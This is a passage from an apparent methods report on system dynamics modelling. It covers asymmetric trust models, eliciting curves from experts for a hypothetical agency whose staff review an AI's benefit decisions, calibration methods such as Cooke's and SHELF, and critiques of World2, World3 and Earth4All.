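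Their model closely resembles the equation above. At each step, trust equals a fraction of its previous value plus a multiple of recent performance plus a constant. The fraction, multiple and constant each change depending on whether performance is good or bad, and extra rules keep trust between 0 and 100 per cent. The model measures performance by comparing the robots' recent rate of finding survivors with half their average rate so far. Williams and colleagues fitted the model to one session and tested it on the next. Letting trust depend on its last two values instead of one barely changed the predictions, which gives some support to the simple form of the equation.

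They sorted participants by how quickly trust adjusted in good and bad spells:

- **Ambivalent (59.2 per cent):** trust adjusted at about the same speed in both, but responded almost three times as strongly to bad performance as to good.
- **Pessimistic (32.6 per cent):** trust was quick to lose and slow to gain.
- **Optimistic (about 8 per cent):** trust was quick to gain and slow to lose.

The percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, not 51, so about four people showed the optimistic pattern. For the pessimistic group, the fitted time constants are roughly 80 steps in bad spells and 330 in good ones, which happens to match the 4 to 1 ratio in the worked example. But the steps appear to last one second, and nobody knows whether the ratio holds over years.

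Another problem with the pessimistic group's equations is that the fitted effect of better performance on trust is negative in both good and bad spells. Either these participants lost trust when the robots improved, or, more plausibly, the performance measure missed what they were reacting to. Still, the experiment makes it hard to defend assuming the same asymmetry between gaining and losing trust for everyone.

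### Slow recovery from feedback

Trust may also recover slowly because of what distrustful people do. System dynamics models have explored this in government computer projects, where agencies have to share knowledge before they know each other well. *Knowledge and the development of interpersonal trust* simulated one such project in New York State from qualitative case data. The results depended on the path the relationship had taken and showed asymmetries between trust and distrust like those in the case. *Trust and Collaboration in Interagency Information Technology Projects* (Luna-Reyes, 2006) put two reinforcing and two balancing loops at the core of the process and found that work with a new partner can start slowly. A later modelling paper, *Knowledge Sharing and Trust in Collaborative Requirements Analysis* (Luna-Reyes, Black and colleagues, 2008), found that trust can depend on how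 fast participants share what they know.

Reproducing a pattern that the literature already describes is a modest test, and project colleagues learn about each other in ways that claimants and an agency don't. But the idea still applies to claimants and an agency. Eiser and White mention evidence that people with low trust avoid others, and so miss chances to learn anything good about them.

Suppose claimants' contact with the agency's office is proportional to their trust, and trust both rises and falls with a time constant of 2 years at normal contact. Once performance is back at 0.7, trust takes 4 years to rise from 0.45 to 0.65, compared with about 3 if contact stays constant. Starting from 0.1, it takes almost 9 years instead of 5. Avoidance on this scale can't explain a 13-year recovery from a moderate loss, but it slows recovery considerably when trust is nearly gone.

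### Scandals and distrust as separate stocks

Some modellers may prefer to include people's memory of scandals. Suppose trust has a time constant of 2 years in both directions, but a scandal adds 0.3 to a stock of bad memories that fades with a time constant of 8 years. Trust moves towards perceived performance minus that stock. If performance stays at 0.7, trust falls from 0.7 to 0.51 over nearly four years and takes about 17 years from the scandal to return to 0.65.

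This looks much like the model with two time constants, but the two predict different responses to ordinary problems. With two time constants, trust recovers slowly from every loss, including one caused by a few months of long queues, whereas with a memory for scandals it recovers slowly only after a scandal. Monthly alternation between 0.7 and 0.3 would leave trust near 0.5 in the scandal model, compared with 0.38 in the model with two time constants. However, the scandal model requires someone to decide which bad events count as scandals, and it is tempting to do so after seeing how far trust fell.

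A model can also keep trust and distrust as two stocks, one fed by good experiences and the other by bad. It can then represent a claimant who trusts the agency to pay on time but distrusts its AI. This needs at least one more time constant and two survey questions instead of one. A single question isn't enough because an answer of 5 on the OECD's scale from 0 to 10 could come from someone with no opinion or from someone with strong feelings both ways.

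### What surveys can identify

In the OECD's latest survey, from late 2025, 40 per cent of people across 33 member countries had high or moderately high trust in their national government (6 to 10 on the scale) and 43 per cent had low or none (0 to 4). In the 18 countries with figures from all three waves, 43.2 per cent had high or moderately high trust in 2021, 40.8 per cent in 2023 and 42.7 per cent in 2025.

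A fall of 2.4 points and a rise of 1.9 don't show that trust is gained about as fast as it is lost, because the modeller can't see the performance that people were responding to. Suppose perceived performance, on the same scale, was constant between waves.

| Time constants | Performance needed, 2021–23 | Performance needed, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years for losses, 8 for gains | 39.4 | 49.4 |
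| 2 years for both | 39.4 | 43.8 |

Both rows reproduce all three survey results exactly. The OECD also asks people how well they think their government makes decisions, but distrust probably lowers these ratings, so they aren't an independent measure of the government's performance.

Trust moved much more in individual countries. In Iceland, Norway, South Korea, Portugal and the United Kingdom, it fell sharply between 2021 and 2023 and rose sharply between 2023 and 2025, ending above its 2021 level in Iceland and South Korea. In Japan it rose 22 points between 2021 and 2025. With a gain constant of 8 years, a rise that large would require perceived performance to have been 56 points above the initial level of trust for all four years, which is hard to believe.

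These rises still don't show that trust in an institution recovers quickly. Britain and South Korea both changed governments between the last two waves, so people were judging different politicians. According to OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), partisanship and the feeling of having a say in politics are most strongly associated with trust. An election can quickly change both, but the agency's staff and software would stay the same, so trust in the agency may behave quite differently.

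Longer series put some limits on the loss and gain constants. The European Union's Eurobarometer survey found that over 50 per cent of Greeks tended to trust their government in 2004 and only 7 per cent in 2012, after the economy collapsed. Even if people had thought the government got nothing right throughout those eight years, the equation would produce that fall only if the loss constant were about 4 years or less. The recovery limits the gain constant much less. Trust peaked at no more than 37 per cent in 2015 and 2020, and if it took until 2020 to climb that far, a gain constant of up to about 20 years would fit. The economy also recovered slowly in that decade, so slow gains in trust may reflect slow gains in performance.

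In the OECD's survey, the share of Greeks who trust their government fell from 32 per cent in 2023 to 24 per cent in 2025 (ot.gr, 2026). The OECD suggests that trust may lag behind more recent improvements in the economy and public services. But in the equation a lag can only delay a rise in trust, and trust falls only when perceived performance is below it. So either Greeks didn't perceive the improvements, or something else was lowering their trust.

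More frequent surveys would show the turning points more clearly. The United States didn't take part in the OECD survey, but Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* used the same question there and found that 27 per cent trusted the federal government, slightly lower than in the Partnership's 2025 survey. Yearly polls like this one or Gallup's still lack an independent record of performance.

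The agency has such a record in its audits, but it would have to wait a long time for an answer. In the worked example, trust two years after the bad spell ends would be 0.50 with a gain constant of 8 years and 0.53 with a gain constant of 5 years. Full recovery would take 13 years in the first case and 8 in the second, but the agency could barely tell the two apart at the two-year point, because a survey of 2,000 claimants that measured trust as a share would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way.

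It would be quicker to compare offices that perform erratically with offices that perform steadily at the same average level. If trust is gained more slowly than it is lost, it should be lower at the erratic offices. In the extreme case, where performance swings monthly between 0.7 and 0.3, the difference would be 12 points, which a survey of a few hundred claimants at each kind of office could detect.

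## Drawing nonlinear relationships from expert judgment

Reviewers at the hypothetical benefits agency spend 6 minutes on a careful check, which gives them time to check 60 per cent of the AI's decisions and catch 42 per cent of all errors. They could check every decision if they spent only 3.6 minutes on each. Whether they would then catch more errors depends on how many they miss when they hurry, which the agency has never measured. The modeller will have to ask people who know the work, and should ask them to draw a curve of the share of errors caught against the time spent per check, because cutting the first minute may do little harm while cutting the fourth may do a great deal.

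Modellers usually enter such a curve as a table function, a list of input and output points with interpolation between them. The input here is load, the hours that proper checks would take divided by the hours available. Checking all 2,000 decisions properly would take 200 hours and the reviewers have 120, so the load is 1.67. The output multiplies the reviewers' detection rate, which is 70 per cent at a load of 1. Suppose experienced reviewers put the multiplier at 0.8 for a load of 1.5 and 0.55 for a load of 2. (These answers, like all the agency's figures, are invented.) Interpolation gives 0.72 at a load of 1.67, so reviewers who checked everything would catch about 50 per cent of errors.

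### The break-even question

The choice reverses if the multiplier at that load is below 0.6, since 0.6 times 70 per cent is 42 per cent. The modeller can therefore advise the agency without the whole curve by asking the experts, "With six minutes per decision, you catch 70 errors in 100. How many would you catch with 3.6 minutes?" The reviewers should check everything if every plausible answer is above 42, and keep sampling if every plausible answer is below 42.

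By the same reasoning, the break-even multiplier at any load is 1 divided by that load. Hurrying through twice as many decisions, for example, catches more errors only if the detection rate falls by less than half.

The modeller should get the answers before revealing the break-even figure. Otherwise, reviewers who dislike being rushed would know which answer lets them keep six minutes per decision. Intermediate options are also worth asking about. On the curve above, checking 1,800 decisions for 4 minutes each catches the same share of errors as checking all 2,000, to within half a percentage point.

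The agency could answer this question without expert judgment. Planting about 300 errors over a few weeks of hurried checking would usually be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 50 per cent from one of 42 per cent. Expert judgment matters more for loads that the agency can't safely test on real claimants.

### Building the curve

Sterman's textbook *Business Dynamics* (2000) teaches the standard procedure, which is to determine as much of the curve as possible before drawing it. The procedure dates back to at least 1976, when Graham's *Parameter Formulation and Estimation in System Dynamics Model* included a section on estimating table functions from extreme conditions, normal points and smooth curvature.

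1. **Normalise both axes.** Divide the input and the output by their reference values. The help pages of Vensim, a simulation program, show why, with a graph of rabbit deaths per year against the number of rabbits. If a longer-lived breed arrives, somebody has to redraw the whole graph. With normalised axes, only a reference value changes. At the agency, if better software cuts a proper check to 5 minutes, the load falls from 1.67 to 1.39 and the curve can stay as it is.
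2. **Fix the reference point.** The curve passes through (1, 1) by definition.
3. **Work out the extremes.** Nobody can catch more than 100 per cent of errors, so even with unlimited time the multiplier can't exceed 1.43, which is 100 divided by 70. At a load of 100, reviewers would have 3.6 seconds per decision and would catch next to nothing.
4. **Reason about the slope.** A small overload may cost little, because reviewers first give up rereading files that looked fine. The curve then steepens, and it flattens out again when only the most blatant errors are left to catch.
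5. **Draw upper and lower curves.** These are the highest and lowest that the experts would defend.

| Load | Break-even | Lower curve | Best estimate | Upper curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1.67 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

On the lower curve, checking everything catches 40 per cent of errors, 2 percentage points fewer than sampling does. On the upper curve it catches 60 per cent, 18 points more than sampling. The possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, so the agency might reasonably go ahead with checking everything without settling which curve is right.

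The table also has to cover every load that the simulation will reach, because most simulation software holds the last value beyond the end of the table. If the AI's decisions double to 4,000 a day, the load of checking them all is 3.33, but a model whose table ends at 2 would still use the multiplier for a load of 2. In that model, reviewers would catch 39 per cent of errors by checking everything and 21 per cent by sampling. If the true multiplier at a load of 3.33 were 0.25, checking everything would catch only 18 per cent, so the model would rank the two policies in the wrong order.

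*Elasticity formulations*, by Kleemann, Dianati and Pedercini, cites Sterman's advice that when a curve changes direction, it probably mixes several causes, which the modeller should separate. For example, reviewers with too little to do might get bored and miss more, so that detection first rises with load and then falls. The two causes would be alertness, which rises with load, and time per check, which falls. The same advice might have helped with the arrows in Coyle's hospital diagram that changed sign.

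Kleemann and colleagues also describe a simpler alternative to the table, a constant-elasticity formula that sets the multiplier to the load raised to a fixed power. The modeller then needs to ask for only one number. To test whether the formula suits a set of points, they divide the logarithm of the output by the logarithm of the input. The reviewers' estimate at a load of 1.5 gives a power of −0.55, and their estimate at 2 gives −0.86. These powers differ, so the formula doesn't suit this curve. If fitted to the first point, it would predict 0.68 at a load of 2, above the reviewers' estimate of 0.55. It also has no ceiling, so it can't represent the limit of 1.43.

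### Nine steps at a chip maker

Experts who can do a job well may never have quantified any part of it. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation to Improve Mental and Formal Models* (Ford and Sterman, 1997), a working paper published as a journal article the next year, notes that most methods for drawing out such knowledge go no further than a diagram, and presents a nine-step method that produces a curve.

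1. The facilitator explains what the model is for and how its parts fit together.
2. The group turns to a single relationship. The facilitator defines its input and output, with units, and hands out an empty graph.
3. The facilitator works through a finished example from another field.
4. Each expert, without talking to the others, pictures the process.
5. Each expert tells the story of it to themselves and makes informal notes.
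6. Each expert writes down anchor points, the values that are true by definition, that physical limits require, or that the expert is confident about, with a reason for each.
7. Each expert plots the points and draws the curve between them, justifying any bend or jump.
8. The experts explain their curves to each other.
9. The group compares the curves and looks for the causes of any differences, without trying to agree.

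Ford and Sterman used the method on a project to develop a new chip at a semiconductor company. They wanted to know how much of one stage engineers could do before an earlier stage was complete. They illustrated this kind of relationship with a ten-storey steel frame, where finishing each floor makes one more floor available to build. In seven workshops of about 45 minutes, with two to five people in each, developers and managers produced 23 estimates of seven such relationships. Twenty of the estimates included separate anchor points.

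The written reasons made mistakes visible. One process engineer drew a curve that ran partly through an impossible region of the graph, where the work completed would exceed the work available, and corrected it during the discussion. Another expert couldn't picture the process until the facilitator helped break the work into named units. When three experts on the design stage compared their curves, they realised that the line should start flat, because most blocks of code had to wait until the first 20 per cent was nearly finished.

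The most useful result was that the experts disagreed about how early designers could start work. A product architect estimated that designers could do 65 per cent of their work once they had 35 per cent of the product definition. Another expert's anchor points imply that they could do about a third of it by then. The marketing representative thought that designers could start even earlier than the architect did, while the designer and the design manager thought they needed roughly half of the specifications before they could do anything significant. Through most of the design stage, the marketer's and the designer's estimates of how much could be done differed by more than half of all the design work. According to Ford and Sterman, this helped the two groups understand why they had been in conflict.

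An average of those curves would match no participant's view of the project. Ford and Sterman used the differences to set the ranges for their sensitivity tests. If the agency's managers and reviewers drew different curves, it could similarly run the model once with each.

They report that the method made the model more accurate and more credible to the participants, but they didn't compare it with any other method. The experts were also describing work they did every day, so their success doesn't show that people can draw a curve for conditions they have never worked in.

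### Thamesmead and the forms that didn't come back

*Dealing with soft variables and data scarcity* (Pluchinotta, Zhou and Zimmermann, 2024) describes a harder case, a model of how often residents of Thamesmead, a London district under regeneration, use its natural spaces. Most of the important variables were soft, such as how safe people feel and whether they know what the spaces offer. Quantifying them took from June 2020 to July 2021 and involved three modellers, four academic experts and 12 stakeholders, including four from the housing association that makes the main decisions.

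The modellers started with about 40 items to quantify and checked the first page of Google Scholar results for each. That and a search for datasets left about 25 items, so they prepared forms for 11 academics. Each form asked for units, baseline values and references, and, if there was no reference, the expert's own estimate of how one variable affects another. A form took 60 to 90 minutes to fill in. Five came back, and the modellers count four experts as taking part. The experts mostly recommended papers instead of giving values.

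The local stakeholders were reluctant too. They wanted the modellers to give them the numbers, which didn't exist. It helped to explain that an estimate was better than nothing and that the modellers would compare it with other data. Pluchinotta and colleagues think they should have spent more time presenting the model and explaining what they needed. The chip engineers answered one question at a time, in a room with a facilitator, after seeing a finished example. But they knew their subject far better than anyone knows what draws people to a park, so the format may be only part of the reason for the difference.

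On a second form, experts ranked the factors that jointly influence a variable, and the modellers calculated weights from the ranks. Ranking is easy, but a ranking doesn't determine the weights. For three factors, one common formula gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and another gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. A modeller who uses ranks should at least run the model with both sets of weights.

After the forms, a sensitivity analysis showed which of the remaining items had much effect on the results. The modellers then held two 90-minute online workshops, in which groups drew how variables such as perceived safety had changed over time. Residents' organisations can draw these graphs more easily than curves relating cause to effect, but the graphs contain less information, because many combinations of poor lighting, neglect and bad news could produce the same five-year fall in perceived safety.

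Pluchinotta and colleagues consider sensitivity analysis useful however much data there is. The agency should run one with rough guesses for everything before it approaches any experts, so that it asks them only about the curves that strongly affect the results. In the finished Thamesmead model, better design for safety and access did little by itself, while community projects and designing spaces with residents, combined with the extra maintenance, did more. The modellers didn't consider the size of these effects reliable and used the results to prompt discussion, which seems right for a model with so many guesses.

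### A curve for irritated customers

A workshop can also aim for agreement. In *Quantifying the Soft Issues*, Akkermans (1995) describes helping a European bank estimate how much business it would lose by closing small branches. Bank experts first defined five levels of customer irritation, from silent acceptance at level 1, through complaints at the counter, to organised protest at level 5. Six of them then drew a curve relating irritation to lost sales. They plotted the average situation first, then the extremes, then the points between. If they couldn't agree on a value, they drew a vertical bar over the plausible range.

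They chose an S-shaped curve. Few customers leave when they are mildly irritated and many more leave as irritation grows, but most stay however angry they are, because moving their savings or debts costs money. Akkermans writes that they didn't always find it easy to agree, but eventually did.

This is a sound way to use an ordinal scale, because the curve gives a separate loss for each level. The distance between levels matters only for values in between, such as an irritation of 3.5, where the model interpolates. The final line runs roughly through the middle of the bars, so it discards the range of the experts' answers, which is their most useful part. The agency should keep that range by drawing upper and lower curves through the ends of the bars.

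### Scoring the experts

When experts disagree and the model needs a single curve, someone has to decide how much weight to give each expert. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that sets the weights by how well experts perform on calibration questions, which they answer alongside the real ones. The modeller knows the answers to these questions, but the experts don't. For each question, experts give a median and a range that they think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true answer. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true answer should fall below the range, nine between the bottom of the range and the median, nine between the median and the top, and one above the range.

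| Where the 20 true answers fall | Ideal expert | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the range | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| In the range, below the median | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| In the range, above the median | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Above the range | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.62 | 0.0001 |

The score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To calculate it, the modeller compares the statistic 2 × 20 × Σ s ln(s/p) with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where s is the observed share in each row and p is the expected share. The statistic is 1.8 for expert A and 20.4 for expert B.

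An expert could score well by always giving enormous ranges, so Cooke's method multiplies the calibration score by a second score for how informative the ranges are. Even if expert B's narrow ranges earn twice expert A's information score, B still gets less than a thousandth of the total weight. The method is good at identifying overconfident experts but poor at ranking the others. With 20 questions, equally well-calibrated experts can get calibration scores anywhere between 0 and 1 by luck, so a score of 0.6 is hardly better evidence of good calibration than a score of 0.3.

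In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first write down their own ranges and medians, then see each other's and argue about the reasons. Finally, they agree on what a rational, impartial observer who had heard the discussion would believe. They don't have to change their minds, which makes agreement easier to reach than it was at the bank.

Suppose the agency's experts agree that the observer would put the multiplier at 0.72, with an even chance that it lies between 0.64 and 0.80. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, there is about a 16 per cent chance that the multiplier is below 0.6, which would make checking everything the worse choice. A manager can use that figure directly. But SHELF doesn't score the experts, so a persuasive and overconfident expert can have more influence on the result than under Cooke's method.

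### Calibration questions for conditions nobody has seen

Cooke's method assumes that people who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the real ones. This is plausible at the agency because its unpublished records can supply questions close to the subject. The modeller might ask how many of the 600 re-decided claims turned out to be wrong, how many claims the staff decided by hand on the day of the last outage, or what share of planted errors reviewers caught in their final hour. Future results work as well as past ones, provided the experts commit to their ranges before the results arrive.

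A modeller can use studies from other fields to test whether experts understand what automation does to people. The experts could predict what share of planted defects programmers resolved in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, or how much the rate at which Polish doctors found growths without AI changed after AI was introduced. The modeller has to exclude experts who already know the results.

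No calibration question can cover a society in which AI does nearly all the work. The closest substitutes are forecasts for the next year or two, such as the share of work that Claude will lead in a future edition of Anthropic's index. An expert whose ranges keep missing those values deserves less weight on the distant question too. Accurate forecasts don't justify more weight, because an expert may make them by extending a trend that later breaks. For the part of a curve beyond anyone's experience, it is safer to run the model with every expert's version than to use the scores to choose between them.

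Language models could reduce some of this work, for example by searching the literature well past the first page of results for all 40 items in a model like the one of Thamesmead. A modeller who also asks a language model for a curve should test it with the same calibration questions as the human experts. These questions must come from unpublished records, because its training data may include the published answers. Asking the same language model 20 times gives 20 samples from one source, so close agreement between them is only weak evidence that they are right.

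### Combining several effects

So far the detection rate has depended only on load. A fuller model would also include skill and perhaps fatigue, and modelers usually multiply such effects together. Coyle points out that even three multipliers of 0.5 give 0.125, a quarter of the 0.5 that would result if only the worst factor mattered.

Multiplying effects also makes it easy to count one of them twice. When reviewers estimate what they would miss at a load of 1.67, they probably imagine a tiring day. If the modeller then adds a multiplier for fatigue, the same tiredness lowers detection a second time. To avoid this, the modeller should either state in the load question what stays constant ("you are rested, and this is the first hour") or leave out the fatigue multiplier. Kleemann and colleagues add that every effect in a product needs the same reference condition, such as the same year. If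 the load curve describes today's reviewers and the skill curve starts from the reviewers of three years ago, the model counts the loss of skill since then twice.

The way effects combine can change the decision. Suppose the reviewers lose enough skill to lower detection to 0.8 of its reference level, even with six minutes per check. Sampling then catches 34 per cent of errors, while the result of checking everything depends on the rule for combining the effects.

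| How haste and lost skill combine | Joint multiplier | Errors caught by checking everything |
|---|---|---|
| Only the worse effect counts | 0.72 | 50% |
| The effects multiply | 0.57 | 40% |
| The losses add up | 0.52 | 36% |
| Each makes the other worse | 0.44 | 31% |

Under the first three rules, the reviewers should still check everything. The last row is an invented answer from experts who think skilled reviewers can work quickly because they know where to look, while unskilled ones need as much time as possible. If that view is right, the agency should go back to sampling.

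Two separate curves don't give the joint effect, so at least one question has to describe the bad conditions together: "You haven't decided a claim by hand for two years, and you have 3.6 minutes. How many errors in 100 would you catch?" The break-even answer is now 34. With three effects, four questions are a reasonable start, one for each effect alone and one for all three at once. If each effect alone gives 0.5 and the joint answer is near 0.125, multiplying is fine. If the joint answer is near 0.5, the worst factor dominates. If it is in between, the modeller should also ask about the three pairs. If the experts can't answer that many questions carefully, the model has too many effects.

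## What critics found in World Dynamics and World3

Forrester's world model, World2, consists largely of table functions multiplied together. He published it in *World Dynamics* (1971) after presenting a global model to the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people concerned about population, pollution and resources. The club then appointed Dennis Meadows, Donella Meadows and others to extend the work. Their model, World3, has about 150 equations in five sectors: population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. It produced the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), in which population and industry typically overshoot what the planet can support and then collapse.

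People often confuse the two models, and some of the best-known criticism of *The Limits to Growth* concerns equations that appear only in World2.

### Quality of life in World2

World2 calculates quality of life by multiplying four numbers, one each for the material standard of living, crowding, food and pollution. Each number comes from a table function and is about 1 under 1970 conditions. Suppose the material standard of living and crowding both double, pollution rises tenfold and food per person stays the same.

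| Input | Level (1970 = 1) | Multiplier in Forrester's table |
|---|---|---|
| Material standard of living | 2 | 1.70 |
| Crowding | 2 | 0.55 |
| Food per person | 1 | 1.00 |
| Pollution | 10 | 0.85 |

The product of the four multipliers is 0.79, so quality of life is about a fifth lower than in 1970. Their average is just over 1, which would make it slightly higher. Whether this world has improved therefore depends on Forrester's choice to multiply rather than average.

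The choice does little harm in World2 because nothing else in the model depends on the final score, though the ratio of the material and food multipliers helps set how much investment goes to farming. A reader who rejects the index can ignore it and still use the model's results for population and pollution. An error in the tables for births and deaths, however, affects everything else.

### Nordhaus on births

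The economist William Nordhaus attacked World2 in "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" (1973). He counted 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships, and wrote that not one came from data or empirical studies. Ugo Bardi, who defends both models, quotes this criticism in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018) and calls it unfair. Forrester and the Meadows team said they had calibrated their models to historical data, though they left the data out of their graphs.

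Nordhaus's most specific objection, made in an interview with Oltmans (1974) in *On Growth*, was that World2 makes population grow faster as people get richer, whereas almost every empirical study had found the opposite. Forrester's tables show why the model does this. The figures below are births and deaths per thousand people a year, with the multipliers for food, crowding and pollution held at 1.

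| Material standard of living (1970 = 1) | Births | Deaths | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| 2 | 34 | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 28 | 14 | 14 |

Births fall as people get richer, but deaths fall faster at first, so population growth rises. If the birth figures for the three richer cases were 12 per cent lower, growth would instead fall as people got richer. Few people could estimate such figures to within 12 per cent from judgment alone.

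Nordhaus plotted birth rates against income for several countries, and the data did not match a curve from World2 that held food, pollution and population density constant. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that he had compared a partial relationship with data in which other variables also changed. As countries got richer, they might also have become more crowded and polluted, which reduces population growth in World2. When Forrester and his colleagues ran the complete model, birth rates fell with income much as in the data.

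The reply is right about Nordhaus's graph, because data from countries with different levels of crowding can't refute a curve that holds crowding constant. But the full run shows only that Forrester's curves can reproduce the pattern together. The reply overstated this result by saying that Nordhaus's data supported the model's assumptions.

A fairer test would use countries where the other variables were favourable. In 1970 Canada and Australia were rich, well fed and sparsely populated. World2's tables imply fast population growth under those conditions, yet births exceeded deaths in both by only 10 to 12 per thousand, about half the world average. Forrester could object that World2 describes only the world as a whole, but then data from single countries can't support it either.

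Nordhaus made a similar complaint about production, saying that doubling both blast furnaces and ore fields would quadruple iron output in the model. Bardi answers in Resilience that the other equations would correct this. They might hold output down in a particular run, but if one part of a model offsets an error in an equation, the error will distort the results as soon as a policy changes that part.

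### What people do when things get scarce

Nordhaus also objected that World2 has no technical progress, although output per unit of input had been rising by 1.5 to 3 per cent a year for a century. He put the model's natural resources at a 400-year supply at the current rate of use. If use grows by 3 per cent a year, they last about 87 years. If better technology halves that growth, they last about 131 years, so even modest progress delays a collapse by decades.

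His other complaint was that nobody in World2 reacts. When resources run short, prices don't rise, firms don't economise and governments do nothing. The commoners in the Maya simulation apparently didn't react either. The same objection applies to any model of disempowerment in which people lose influence year after year without trying to get it back. A modeller who believes resistance would fail should still include it, and use the simulation to find out how strong it would need to be to succeed.

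Nordhaus told Oltmans that changing the population assumption alone made World2's results "absolutely different". He had used a simplified version of the model and replaced rapid population growth with zero growth or a slight decline. In that version, people became richer than ever before. This shows how much the results depend on population, but zero growth is a far bigger change than the 12 per cent that would reverse the relationship in the table.

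### One curve in World3

World3 calculates life expectancy by multiplying 28 years by factors for food, health services, crowding and pollution. The model's technical documentation, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World* (1974), sets the pollution index to 1 in 1970 and gives its effect on life expectancy as a table function. The last two columns below show this effect on a population that would otherwise have a life expectancy of 60 years and a constant size.

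| Pollution index | Multiplier | Life expectancy | Deaths per thousand a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 60 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 59 | 17 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 51 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 12 | 83 |

At a pollution index of 100, no plausible birth rate could offset the deaths. The curve therefore has a large effect in scenarios where pollution gets that high and almost none in the others.

Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976) reported that critics thought the study's treatment of the biological effects of pollutants was perhaps its weakest part, because the equations rested largely on opinion. Meadows answered that the numbers were good because the model fitted actual trends from 1900 to 1970. But the pollution index only reached 1 in 1970, and up to that point the curve shortens lives by a thousandth at most. World3 would have fitted those seventy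 years equally well if the multiplier at an index of 100 had been 0.9 instead of 0.2.

### The Sussex critique

*Models of Doom* (1973), by the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit, was the most detailed early audit of the two models. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* calls it the most carefully argued rebuttal of *The Limits to Growth*. The Sussex team worked from a preliminary draft of World3's technical reports and ran the models themselves. They found that adding continual technical progress to the sectors that lacked it could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

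According to Bardi, their chapter on the structure of the models goes through the data in detail, criticising some approximations and finding some data insufficient for the purpose. They didn't repeat Nordhaus's charge that the modellers had no data. Their specific criticisms are more useful than that blanket accusation because a modeller can use them to decide which numbers to improve.

The Meadows team responded that the two groups had different concepts of humanity's place in the world and that there was no objective way to decide between them. *The World Model Controversy* (2005) similarly finds that the dispute involved disagreements about both facts and theories and principles and values. That describes the dispute as a whole fairly, but the rate of technical progress is a factual matter. The two sides could at least have agreed on how much progress would prevent a collapse, then argued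 about whether to expect it.

### How much the inputs matter

Critics also accused World3 of being too sensitive to small changes in its parameters. Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976) examined this early, in *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*, and several later papers build on their work. Heath (2019) ran the model many times with errors in the input data and found that the normalised standard deviation of population was 0.43. If the average run had 6 billion people, the standard deviation would be about 2.6 billion, so the model is a poor guide to how many people will be alive. The trends stayed predictable despite the errors.

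World3 is therefore better at showing the general shape of a future than its size. But an analysis of input errors leaves the equations unchanged, so it can't show whether that shape would hold under different assumptions about technology or pollution, which the critics mostly disputed.

### Comparisons with later history

Graham Turner compared World3's scenarios with observed data in 2008 and 2014, and found that the world had stayed close to the standard run, in which resources become scarce and industry collapses. Defenders of the model often cite this result, and most long-range forecasts do not stay roughly accurate for fifty years.

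Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021 with newer data and four scenarios. The standard run was no longer one of the two best fits. One of those two assumes twice the resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumes exceptional technical progress, and output declines without collapsing. Both match the past about equally well, so we can't tell from the match which future to expect.

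In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to fit recent data. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, with most peaks somewhat higher and a few years later. The collapse therefore doesn't depend on the original parameter values, at least within World3's structure. The result isn't independent evidence for that structure, because the recalibration didn't change the equations.

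Two model structures can fit the same history but give different forecasts. At the invented benefits agency, the staff's unaided accuracy on routine claims fell from 90 to 75 per cent in three years. One modeller assumes that it falls by 5 percentage points every year. Another assumes that the decline slows as accuracy approaches 50 per cent, because some knowledge of the rules never fades. Their curves differ by less than 1 point throughout the three years, which is too little to detect with a yearly test of 700 claims, whose margin of error is about 3 points either way. After ten years, accuracy is 40 per cent in the first model and 58 per cent in the second.

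More years of testing would separate the two, but the agency could do so sooner by testing staff at a similar office that has used AI for longer.

### Wellbeing and tension in Earth4All

Jorgen Randers, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, built the global model Earth4All with colleagues for the book *Earth for All* (2022). The model runs from 1980 to 2100 and treats soft variables as central. *The Earth4All scenarios* (Stoknes, Collste et al., 2025) describes the model's wellbeing index, which has five components.

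| Component | What the model measures | What the measure could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Workers' disposable income | How employers treat their workers |
| Nature | Global warming | Loss of species |
| Institutions | Government spending per person | Whether the spending achieves anything |
| Fairness | Owners' share of income divided by workers' share | Inequality among workers |
| Participation | How fast people think wellbeing is improving | Whether citizens can influence decisions |

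The last row is the most worrying for studying human leverage. If AI ran every government and incomes kept rising, participation would score well even though nobody participated. The measure also depends only on change, so a population that has been content for thirty years gets the same score as one that has been miserable for thirty years.

Perceived progress also creates a reinforcing loop, since higher wellbeing gives people a sense of progress, which raises wellbeing further. People may respond this way, but the index would contain the loop even if they didn't, because perceived progress is one of its components.

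In the model by Stoknes and colleagues, social tension rises when people see less progress than they consider acceptable, and it makes reforms take longer. They hypothesize that tension will obstruct long-term policy, and they say that reproducing the period from 1980 to 2022 is by no means a thorough validation of the model. The strength of the effect is therefore still an assumption.

### The dispute over Earth4All

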